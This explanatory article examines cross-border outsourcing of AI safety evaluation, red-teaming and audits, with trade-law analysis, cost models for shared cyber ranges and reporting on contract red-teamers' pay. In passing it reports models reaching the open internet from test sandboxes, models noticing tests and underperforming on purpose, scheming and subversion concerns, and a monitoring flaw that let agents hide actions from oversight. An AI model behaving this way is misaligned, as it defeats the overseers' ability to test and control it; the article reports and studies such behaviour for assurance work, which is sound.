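# Cross-border outsourcing of AI safety evaluation, red-teaming and audit work

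## What is outsourced, who does it and when it crosses a border

AI assurance is the work of checking and reporting whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets stated safety claims. The developers that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do much of this work with their own staff and hand part of it to security companies, non-profit research groups, consultancies and government institutes. Some of these evaluators are in other countries. For instance, an Israeli company runs hacking tests on American models, and a British government institute examines American models before release.

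"Outsourcing" is a slightly awkward word for this work. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry association, lists three functions for an outside tester: confirming the developer's results by repeating tests or checking the reasoning, examining the same safety claim with methods the tester chooses, and supplying skills and staff the developer lacks. Supplying staff is outsourcing in the ordinary business sense, since the developer buys work it might have done itself. Confirmation is different, because a developer cannot independently confirm its own results, however many people it hires. One contract can cover both kinds of work, which is part of why the trade is hard to classify.

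### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a defined task and scoring. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote before taking its present name in February 2025, describes a common form called capture-the-flag. Evaluators hide a "flag" in a target computer system, give the model software tools, and have a program record whether the model finds the flag. For open-ended written answers, a second model grades against a rubric written by specialists, and the institute calibrates those grades against human ones. To give the scores a point of comparison, the institute also runs its tests on experts, non-experts or other leading models.

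Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to defeat a system's safeguards or make it behave harmfully. An AISI specialist may take a model through the steps of a particular crime to see how much it helps, or may start with only a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and let the model's responses direct the test. Red-teaming produces a list of failures that records which requests got through, what the model did with them, and which safeguard failed. The length of that list is weak evidence about safety. AISI notes that red-teaming usually covers fewer areas than automated tests and that testers usually try each scenario only once, so a list may be short because the model is robust or because the testing was brief.

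An audit examines a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria and ends in a signed conclusion. AI has few clear examples, and the closest come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report on models that automate AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's complaints was that a survey of model use on which Anthropic had relied provided little information about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Such a review draws on material that no outside test could produce. For an earlier review, in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

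These reviews still fall short of what an accountant would call an audit, mainly because there are no agreed criteria. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. The Frontier Model Forum leaves auditing out of its account of outside assessment, and AISI thought the science too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. For now, a signed opinion on an AI developer therefore rests largely on the evaluator's own choice of criteria and reputation. When that opinion crosses a border, it is useful only as far as its recipients trust the signer, whereas a laboratory abroad can try to reproduce a test score.

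What an evaluator can find also depends on how much of the model and the developer's information it may see. At the lowest level of access, it sends the model ordinary queries, as any customer could. Higher levels add unreleased versions, internal records or the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model). The highest level now in use is that of the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic by mid-October 2026, but could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators at the lowest conduct a narrow investigation and need approval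 to publish. Access goes to particular people more than to organisations. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

### Who tests for whom

The clearest commercial case is Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, which four of the world's largest AI companies have used. It builds closed environments designed to let unreleased models attempt cyberattacks without touching real systems, but in 2026 several developers disclosed that models had reached the open internet from its tests. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that American venture funds led an $80 million investment in the company in 2025, at a valuation of $450 million. Co-founder Omer Nevo says in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’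 hacking storm* that the company has 50 employees and works with governments as well as the leading developers.

Accenture, by contrast, is a huge consultancy that is new to this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead a programme of evaluation, red-teaming and safeguard testing, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such capacity over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement is not exclusive, and Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

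The table sets these two beside the main non-profit and government evaluators, as the relationships stood in late 2026.

| Evaluator | Home | Developers | Work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, company | Tel Aviv, Israel | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Cybersecurity tests in closed environments, often before release | The developers, as clients |
| Accenture, through Faculty | Ireland (parent company); Faculty began in London | Anthropic, with others to follow | Evaluation, red-teaming, safeguard tests | Anthropic, directly |
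| METR, non-profit | Berkeley, California | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Capability evaluations, reviews of risk reports, embedded evaluation | Donors; developers supply access and usage credits |
| SecureBio, non-profit | United States | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Reuters names no payer |
| AISI, government body | United Kingdom | Anthropic and other large developers | Evaluation and expert red-teaming, before and after release | The British government |

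Irregular's address comes from *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם*, in the Hebrew edition of Globes. METR's comes from Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Two other kinds of supplier do this work. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. OpenAI included Apollo's findings on its o1 model in the model's safety documentation in 2024. Contract red-teaming firms recruit workers, sometimes in many countries and languages, to write prompts that might provoke harmful outputs. The developer pays the firm and the firm pays the workers, who may never deal with the developer.

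For the American developers, then, METR and SecureBio are domestic and the other named evaluators are foreign in at least one respect. Money can cross a border even when the testing does not. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* names AISI among the public institutions that fund METR. If that is right, British public money helps support a Californian non-profit that examines a Californian company. A test can also cross a border without a contract or any cooperation from the developer. METR's *Featured Research* lists 2025 evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. METR could do this because the developers had published the models' weights for anyone to download.

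### Four ways for a test to cross a border

The General Agreement on Trade in Services, the World Trade Organization's treaty on services, sorts such cases into four modes of supply. A country can open its market to one mode while keeping another closed.

In cross-border supply, workers provide a service to a client in another country without leaving their own. For example, a tester in Tel Aviv sends queries over an interface to a model on servers in the United States and returns a report. Irregular's work for American developers counts as cross-border supply to the extent that its staff do it from Israel. So does the work of any contract worker who red-teams a foreign company's model remotely.

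In consumption abroad, the customer goes to the supplier. For example, a developer's engineers might fly to a secure site in another country and sit with their model while government chemists test it. This is plausible because classified data is hard to move. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside testing is particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack both the data and the expertise. Trade lawyers also use this mode when only the customer's property goes abroad, such as a ship sent for repair. By analogy, the mode might cover a copy of the model that the developer installs on a foreign evaluator's servers, but this looks just as much like remote supply, and the scheme's drafters did not have AI models in mind.

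Commercial presence means a local office. Accenture's parent company is Irish, but the group has a large American business. If American employees of an American subsidiary tested Anthropic's models, the work would stay in the United States, but the supplier would still count as foreign under the treaty, because the test is who owns or controls the subsidiary.

The last mode is the presence of natural persons, in which the supplier's staff travel to the customer and work there for a time. An embedded evaluator who comes from abroad fits this mode almost perfectly. Anthropic wants such evaluators to observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees, and much of that is hard to do from another continent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor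 as none. He told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily". If he is right, the most thorough cross-border assurance depends heavily on whether auditors can get visas.

One contract can use several modes. Faculty could run automated tests from London, send a few of its London staff to San Francisco and use staff in Accenture's American offices for the rest. Even if the client received a single report, the work would count as three different imports under trade law.

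### Three meanings of "foreign"

People may call an evaluator foreign because of where the organisation is incorporated, where its staff work, or what nationality the staff hold. These criteria often point to different countries, and which criterion matters depends on the law.

Incorporation and ownership matter most in trade law because they determine which government can complain on a company's behalf when another country shuts it out. However, they can obscure where the work is done. A start-up whose engineers all work in Israel may have a parent company in Delaware for the convenience of American investors. A contract between that parent and a Californian developer is formally domestic, although all the testing happens abroad.

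Where staff work affects practical questions such as which country's police can seize their laptops, which country's employment law protects them, and whether details of an unreleased model leave the developer's country.

Nationality matters most in export control. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, a rule known as deemed export. Suppose a British citizen on a temporary visa works for METR in Berkeley and has a desk at Anthropic in San Francisco. Her work would ordinarily not count as trade under the treaty on services, because METR is American and she works in the United States. Yet if Anthropic showed her controlled technology, it would be exporting to the United Kingdom. If an American citizen tested the same model in Tel Aviv for an Israeli firm, the transfer would be an export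 despite her citizenship, because the technology would have physically left the United States. Whether the material an evaluator sees is in fact controlled is a separate and difficult question.

### Sales and free testing

Irregular and Accenture sell a service, while AISI is a British state body that tests to inform its own government, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic gives AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to its systems for ongoing testing. An institute that tests under a voluntary agreement has no customers or fees to lose, but it can lose its access.

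The treaty on services may not cover work by government bodies such as the AI Security Institute (AISI). It excludes services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority, meaning those supplied neither on a commercial basis nor in competition with other suppliers. AISI meets the first condition if it charges nothing. It is less clear that AISI meets the second. AISI says that it has chosen areas where government adds something, above all national security, and that it will not duplicate efforts elsewhere, which supports the case that it does not compete. But it also tests models for offensive cyber skills, which is the whole business of the company Irregular.

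METR fits neither category, because it takes no compensation for its risk assessments and, as a private body, cannot claim governmental authority. The treaty's definition of a service does not require payment, but European Union law more or less does, since it describes services as "normally provided for remuneration". A free evaluation by a foreign non-profit could therefore count as trade under the treaty but not under EU law. This matters little while developers welcome free testers. It would matter more if a government began to require outside evaluation, because a foreign company shut out of that work could ask its own government to bring a trade complaint, while a foreign institute that tests as a public authority probably could not.

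## Which testing tasks can be done from another country

Testing an AI model involves separate jobs, some of which are much harder to do from another country than others. *Trading Tasks* (2008), by Gene Grossman and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, models production as a list of tasks that a firm can rank from the easiest to the hardest to do abroad. In slightly simplified notation, task i takes m(i) times as much labour abroad as at home, because instructing and supervising people at a distance takes effort. If the home wage is w and the foreign wage is w*, the firm sends a task abroad whenever m(i) × w* is less than w. When communication gets cheaper, m(i) falls and firms send more tasks abroad. They also save on the tasks they had already sent, and the paper shows that this saving can even raise home wages for the kind of worker whose tasks are moving abroad.

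Outside contract red-teaming, low foreign wages probably explain little of the trade in AI testing. A developer uses Irregular in Tel Aviv or AISI in London mainly for skills or information that the developer lacks. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's later paper, *Task Trade between Similar Countries* (2012), fits this trade better. In its model, countries have similar technology and workforces, but a task becomes cheaper in a country as firms there do more of it, so countries specialise in different tasks. Tasks that are very costly to do at a distance may still be done in the home country.

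### Seven steps in one engagement

The table splits a typical engagement into steps. The ratings in the last column are judgements based on the cases below, since nobody has measured m(i) for AI testing.

| Step | What must travel | How easily it crosses a border |
|---|---|---|
| Define the threat | Specialist knowledge, some of it classified | Easily if public; otherwise only between close allies |
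| Build the test | Designs, code and specialists' time | Easily |
| Obtain access | Credentials or a copy of the model, and the developer's permission | Easily for ordinary queries; with difficulty for weights and internal records |
| Run the test | Queries in one direction, outputs in the other | Very easily |
| Interpret the results | Logs, and knowledge of how the developer trained the model | Logs easily; the rest with difficulty |
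| Inspect the developer's practices | Evaluators, or else internal records and employees' time | With difficulty |
| Sign the report | The signer's reputation and, where a law demands one, a licence | Easily for voluntary reports; badly for statutory ones |

Defining the threat means deciding which harm to look for and how capable an attacker to assume. Much of the relevant knowledge about hacking is public, but knowledge about weapons often is not, and a government may share it with one ally and refuse another. The developer also has to contribute because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, developers' internal teams know their own systems deeply.

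Building the test is much easier to do from another country. Some tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or programs can attempt attacks without harming real systems. The American security company SpecterOps helped Britain's AISI build its hardest range, Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom ones, and hosting for both on its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, so a foreign buyer can rent a test without anyone travelling.

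The border starts to matter when a test requires access that the developer controls. AISI ran Zero Energy on models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and an evaluator abroad needs the developer's cooperation to do that with a model whose weights are private. A government can usually compel only companies that are established in its territory or sell there, so a foreign evaluator mostly gets what the developer agrees to give. The time allowed for testing also varies, from less than a week before release to more than 20 business days. A short window favours an evaluator that has already built its test.

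Deeper remote access is possible in principle. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals, and they describe security measures that would let evaluators do this remotely while protecting both sides' secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to guard their test sets. A developer that learns the questions can train on them, and a high score then means very little.

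Distance hardly affects the running of a test. A typical Zero Energy run took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours with no human help, so the evaluators' location made no difference. But developers can also easily keep such automated work in-house. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that automation can reduce the need to outsource some services. Cheap automation weakens the case for hiring extra testers abroad, but not for having outsiders confirm the results.

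Some interpretation of results, though not all, is desk work that anyone could do from the logs. A score alone leaves out important details about the test. In the Zero Energy range, for example, a faulty router setting let the models pose as machines inside the simulated network, so they reached protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. The range also had no human defenders and no cloud services, which most real organisations use. AISI published these details, so a reader in another country can take them into account.

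Other context, such as how a model was trained, is harder to pass on. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Knowing how the developer trained the model is one way to judge whether a result will carry over. Apollo Research, which argues strongly for outside evaluation, concedes that developers have far more context on their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly build up.

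### What sharing a test saves

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts at an attacking machine with no login details and has to take administrative control of the part of the network that holds the research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike an earlier range, has no deliberately planted route in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

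The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and cost $168. Building takes months of skilled work, while each use costs a few hundred dollars. This is roughly the cost structure of software, and it makes duplication wasteful.

Suppose N countries each want r runs of the same test. Let F be the cost of building it, c the cost of each run, and t the cost of transferring the test to one more country, including legal agreements, secure hosting and staff training. If every country builds its own, the total is

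N × (F + r × c).

If one country builds the test and the other N − 1 receive it, the total is

F + N × r × c + (N − 1) × t.

Subtracting one from the other gives a saving of (N − 1) × (F − t), so sharing saves money as long as t is less than F. The cost of runs cancels out because every country pays it either way. Adding countries increases the saving but does not change the break-even point, t = F.

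This example uses two figures from AISI's range: the median price of $168 a run and the five months it took to build. The other inputs are assumptions. If six specialists, each costing $20,000 a month, built the range, F is $600,000. If ten countries want 12 runs each, each would pay about $2,000 at the median price.

| Assumed transfer cost t, per country | Ten separate tests | One shared test | Saving from sharing |
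|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $6.02 million | $1.07 million | $4.95 million |
| $300,000 | $6.02 million | $3.32 million | $2.70 million |
| $600,000 | $6.02 million | $6.02 million | None |
| $800,000 | $6.02 million | $7.82 million | A loss of $1.80 million |

The countries could also accept the builder's results without running the test themselves, which would raise the break-even value of t from $600,000 to about $602,000. A country that accepts a foreign test but insists on doing its own runs therefore pays only about $2,000 more, provided that the developer allows it. Getting that permission is harder than paying for the runs. OpenAI may be willing to give one trusted institute a version of its model without cyber safeguards, but much less willing to give it to ten.

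The simple formula overstates the benefit of sharing, mainly because it treats a second test as pure duplication. A separately built range would probably not have had the same router fault, whereas ten countries using copies of Zero Energy would all have started their models in the wrong place. In a similar commercial case in 2026, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures of escaped models to the same underlying issue in one test scenario, according to SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. If each country puts a value v on having an independent test, sharing is worthwhile only while t is below F − v. If we assume v is $200,000, the limit on t drops to $400,000. The formula also leaves out whatever the nine receiving countries lose by never learning to build a range.

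Some of the building work may be local in any case. The closest working example is an exercise for people, Nato's Cyber Coalition. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that 34 countries defended simulated networks on a range that belongs to Estonia's defence ministry. Of some 1,800 participants, about 200 exercise leaders worked in Tallinn and most of the others connected from home. Planners wrote general storylines, and each country adapted them to its own infrastructure. If a quarter of F is local work of this kind (another assumption), each country pays $150,000 whatever happens and the limit on t is $450,000. The exercise is good evidence that dozens of governments can use one range remotely, but poor evidence about access to models, because the participants were allied staff in training and no company had to trust them with an unreleased product.

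Standing agreements between governments, however, are worth more the faster tests become outdated. AISI says that models solved the Zero Energy range the first time it used it (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The range is still useful because it separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI expects to test other developers' models. But measuring the next generation will require a new or rebuilt range, and AISI already plans a version with stronger isolation and two starting positions. If one agreement covers k successive tests, each as expensive as the last, sharing saves money until the agreement costs k × F per country, or $1.8 million for three tests. If lawyers and security officials have to clear every new version from scratch, the limit returns to $600,000 per version.

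### Services that the buyer cannot judge

This arithmetic holds only if everyone can tell a good test from a bad one. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence qualities" for product features that a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use. For example, a motorist whose car runs well after a repair does not know whether it needed the new part. The mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, so he has an incentive to exaggerate the problem. Darby and Karni argued that competition limits such fraud but does not eliminate it.

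Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) combines the later research into one model. A customer has either a serious problem or a minor one. The expert finds out which, chooses an expensive or a cheap treatment, and sends a bill. The expert can do too little, do too much, or charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. If customers are alike and stay with the expert who diagnosed them, the model predicts efficient service when customers can check which treatment was given (verifiability) or when the expert is held responsible for a treatment that fails (liability). Under verifiability, experts attract customers with prices that earn the same margin on both treatments, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one. Under liability, a single price for both treatments rules out overcharging, and the expert picks the cheapest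 one that works.

The main danger in AI testing is doing too little, because a thin test that finds nothing looks much like a thorough test of a safe model. Logs help verify the work and can be sent abroad as easily as test results. They can prove how many runs took place, on which version of the model and in what configuration. SC Media's commentary proposes roughly this, a "receipt" for every evaluation. But logs cannot prove that the evaluator tried hard enough. AISI itself says that better software tools or bigger budgets might have improved the models' results on Zero Energy, so even GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are somewhat ambiguous.

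Liability is weaker because a missed danger may never come to light, or may surface years later in circumstances the test did not cover, and suing an evaluator in another country is slow and uncertain. The analogy also fails in an important respect, because Dulleck and Kerschbamer's customer wants the problem fixed, whereas a developer may prefer a favorable report. The people who most need an accurate report, such as users and foreign governments, are usually not the customers.

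Nordås (2024), in *Technical Standards in Services and Trade Governance*, observes that many services cannot be measured, so buyers tend to deal with suppliers they already know or rely on licences that set a minimum quality. She argues that common standards could let strangers trade with more confidence. She also notes that standards bodies normally review a standard every five years, which is slow for AI testing, where a five-month project can fail the first time it is used. A standard for how evaluators keep logs or disclose their limitations would probably stay useful for longer than a standard set of tests.

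Financial auditing shows that licences can solve the quality problem while closing the market. The OECD's Services Trade Restrictiveness Index, which scores countries' rules from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed), rates accounting and auditing as more restricted on average than computer services or engineering. Most of the barriers are limits on foreign entry and on the movement of people, such as rules that reserve statutory audits for locally licensed professionals or require them to own most of an audit firm. Scores are much lower in a separate OECD index for trade within the European Economic Area, which suggests that governments relax these rules when they trust each other's supervision.

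Building or running AI tests currently requires no professional licence, so these steps resemble computer services and can be traded about as freely. But if a law began to require a signed opinion on a developer's safety, the legislature would have an obvious precedent for allowing only domestic firms to sign it. A foreign evaluator could then end up doing most of the work under another firm's name.

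### Whether evaluators have to be on the premises

Until recently, most outside testing dealt with a finished or nearly finished model, so evaluators could work remotely with little more than an internet connection. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to bring outside evaluators into their companies to follow models during training and internal use. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how METR proposes to investigate incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. All of this work requires repeated contact with the company over weeks or months.

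Apollo Research, the London organisation that tests for scheming, has made a detailed case for the change, starting from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that some models reason about how to respond once they notice a test, and that models may underperform on purpose or act more cooperatively than usual. An evaluator who sees only the outputs then has trouble telling a safe model from one that has noticed the test.

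In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the central worry is subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. Apollo argues that a developer can continue safely only if it can confidently make four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
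- The model never attempted it while the developer's own staff were using the model.
- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

A remote evaluator who has only the finished model can help check the claim about evaluations but can do very little on the others. Checking those requires training records, logs of internal use and details of the monitoring system's design, which developers rarely share with outsiders. Apollo therefore concludes that evaluators need deep and persistent access.

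The argument that evaluators need deep access to a model is convincing, but the argument that they need to be on site is much less so. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) called for techniques that look inside the model, which an evaluator can use from any city if the developer provides a secure connection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months, examining one area for each of the four claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what OpenAI will provide: relevant code and datasets, results of training runs with available reasoning traces and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. These are all files or connections, so none of them physically requires the evaluators to work in OpenAI's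 office.

Developers keep evaluators on site largely because they fear leaks. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the premises. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the patches.

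This is the best evidence so far that inside access helps testers find problems, and it came from only two people in three weeks. It does not show whether they had to be there in person, because the pilot had no remote team with the same code and documents for comparison. A careful reader working remotely might also find a flaw in a monitoring system from its code.

Evaluators who work on site may still learn things without asking. They can overhear that a team is worried about a training run, or notice that a relevant log exists. Maurice Chiodo's view that auditors mainly need access to people also supports working on site. But OpenAI's terms reduce this advantage by allowing Apollo's staff to speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest candidates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that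 Apollo cannot publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. He argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Interviews on such terms could mostly take place by video call.

Neither working on site nor having deeper access would fix a badly designed test. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Training records would at least give the evaluator more to check a striking anecdote against. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in concluding that outsiders need much more access. O'Brien reaches a milder version of that conclusion, recommending standardised third-party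 access alongside other measures, such as keeping models' reasoning readable to humans.

The deeper work is hard to do from another country mainly because developers will not let the material leave their control, a policy they could change. Even under the current policy, a British evaluator could use a company computer at the London offices of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind without leaving the country. The material would still have to cross a border, and whether export law allows that is a separate question.

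Embedded evaluation also lacks the cost advantage that made Zero Energy worth sharing. Six people for four months is 24 months of skilled labour, or $480,000 at the salary assumed earlier, and most of it goes on learning about one company. A second country cannot rerun the work for $168. Ten countries could not each send six people to OpenAI either, because that would put 60 outsiders in its offices. In practice, other countries can share only the report, and the version they see may leave out a good deal. OpenAI received 61 pages from METR and Redwood, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Apollo has argued that this can be a strength, since a third party can review sensitive internals and publish only its conclusion, giving the developer credibility without exposing its secrets, but a foreign government would have to accept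 that conclusion without being able to check it.

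## Red-teaming by contract workers and local-language testers

Contract red-teamers usually get only a chat window and a page of instructions, and sometimes aren't told whose model they are testing, whereas an embedded evaluator may spend months reading a developer's code and records. This makes contract red-teaming very easy to send abroad. One reason to do so is that people in poorer countries will accept lower pay. Another is that people who speak Khmer or Thai can find failures that an English-speaking team would miss.

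Much of the reporting on this workforce is about two related jobs, content moderation and data labelling. Content moderators decide whether a user's post should stay online, and data labellers attach categories or scores to existing material. Red-teamers have to produce the harmful exchange themselves, often by playing someone who wants it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this repeated role-play creates distinct mental-health needs. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews with people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, also distinguishes red-teaming from other data work by its adversarial purpose. But *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that AI companies use the same crowdwork platforms for all three jobs. Evidence about labellers' contracts and pay therefore probably applies to red-teaming better than evidence about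 what labelling is like.

### From the developer to the worker

More than one firm can stand between the developer and the worker. The main contractor may pass the job to a subsidiary, another data company or an online platform, which then offers it to individuals. CWA, an American union, describes long subcontracting chains in data work generally. Tech Policy Press reports that some contracts pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, so a worker with a complaint may have to pursue a firm with no physical office. Scale AI's platform Outlier treats its workers as independent contractors and pays them per task.

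The ethics statement of *SURE* (2026), a Korean AI safety dataset, is unusually clear about what the researchers required of their contractor and what they left to it. They hired crowdworkers through a data company and supplied detailed guidelines. They told the company to warn workers about harmful content and explain the purpose of the work, but let it set pay using its own methods and unit rates.

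The wording of the instructions can change what a red-teaming exercise finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, including one from Anthropic and one from AISI, and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model, which made 100 attacks per version on each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. Very broad and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Including examples in the instructions was associated with more successful attacks, and explicitly defining harm was associated with fewer.

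The attackers in that experiment were programs, so people may respond differently. Still, a subcontractor that translates the instructions or cuts the examples to save space could change the results without the developer knowing. Feffer and colleagues want every red-teaming report to disclose its instructions. That seems right, and when the work passes through several contractors, the report should disclose the version the workers read.

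Testers send successful prompts and the model's answers back up the chain, but these may not reach the client. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it, including two outsourced red-teamers. One of the two said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. The other's team found a way into the back end of a weather-prediction system, and its furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop. This is a tiny sample, and neither man describes a cross-border contract. A foreign client would find it even harder to learn of such pressure, because it deals with the contractor, not the testers.

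The testers often cannot tell anyone else. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that non-disclosure agreements have historically kept workers from speaking up about their conditions. A developer has good reason to keep an unreleased model secret, but a broadly worded agreement may also deter a worker from warning a regulator about a dangerous failure. According to SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, one crowdwork platform that Google used also required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. SOMO also cites September 2025 reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose American staff were improving Google's Gemini models, fired workers who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. Those workers were not red-teamers, but a red-teamer at a similar contractor would have reason to worry about raising such concerns.

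### What the work pays

The best-known pay figures come from Kenya and concern labelling. In 2021 and 2022, workers in Nairobi labelled violent and sexual text for Sama, an American outsourcing company, so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material. They read harmful text but did not try to make a model produce it. The trade publication Outsource Accelerator puts pay at firms like Sama as low as $1.50 to $2 an hour, against the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Sama for each worker. On those figures, workers received 12% to 16% of the contract price. Some of the rest must have paid for supervision and offices, so it was not all profit, but the hourly rate a developer pays is a poor guide to what workers earn.

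Pay figures for red-teaming are scarcer and mostly come from outside the commercial chain. For a university study in South Korea, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) paid 20 participants $38 each for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. A data company working to a fixed price might pay much less.

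Organisers can also pay for red-teaming with prizes. AISI and the company Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest in March and April 2025, in which people tried to make 22 anonymous models carry out harmful actions. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. The prizes come to about 10 cents per attempt, or $2.77 per success. These figures are not wages, since contestants choose to enter and may enjoy the challenge, but they show how cheaply an organiser can buy attacks when entrants risk earning nothing.

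Developers now say they set minimum standards for their suppliers. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour and to follow wellbeing rules for sensitive content. OpenAI said it has strict rules on fair compensation and workplace safety. These are the companies' own accounts, and an hourly minimum fully protects workers only if all their hours are paid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platform and received no pay for 7.8 of them. If a $16 minimum covered only the paid hours, such a worker would earn about $10.50 per hour worked.

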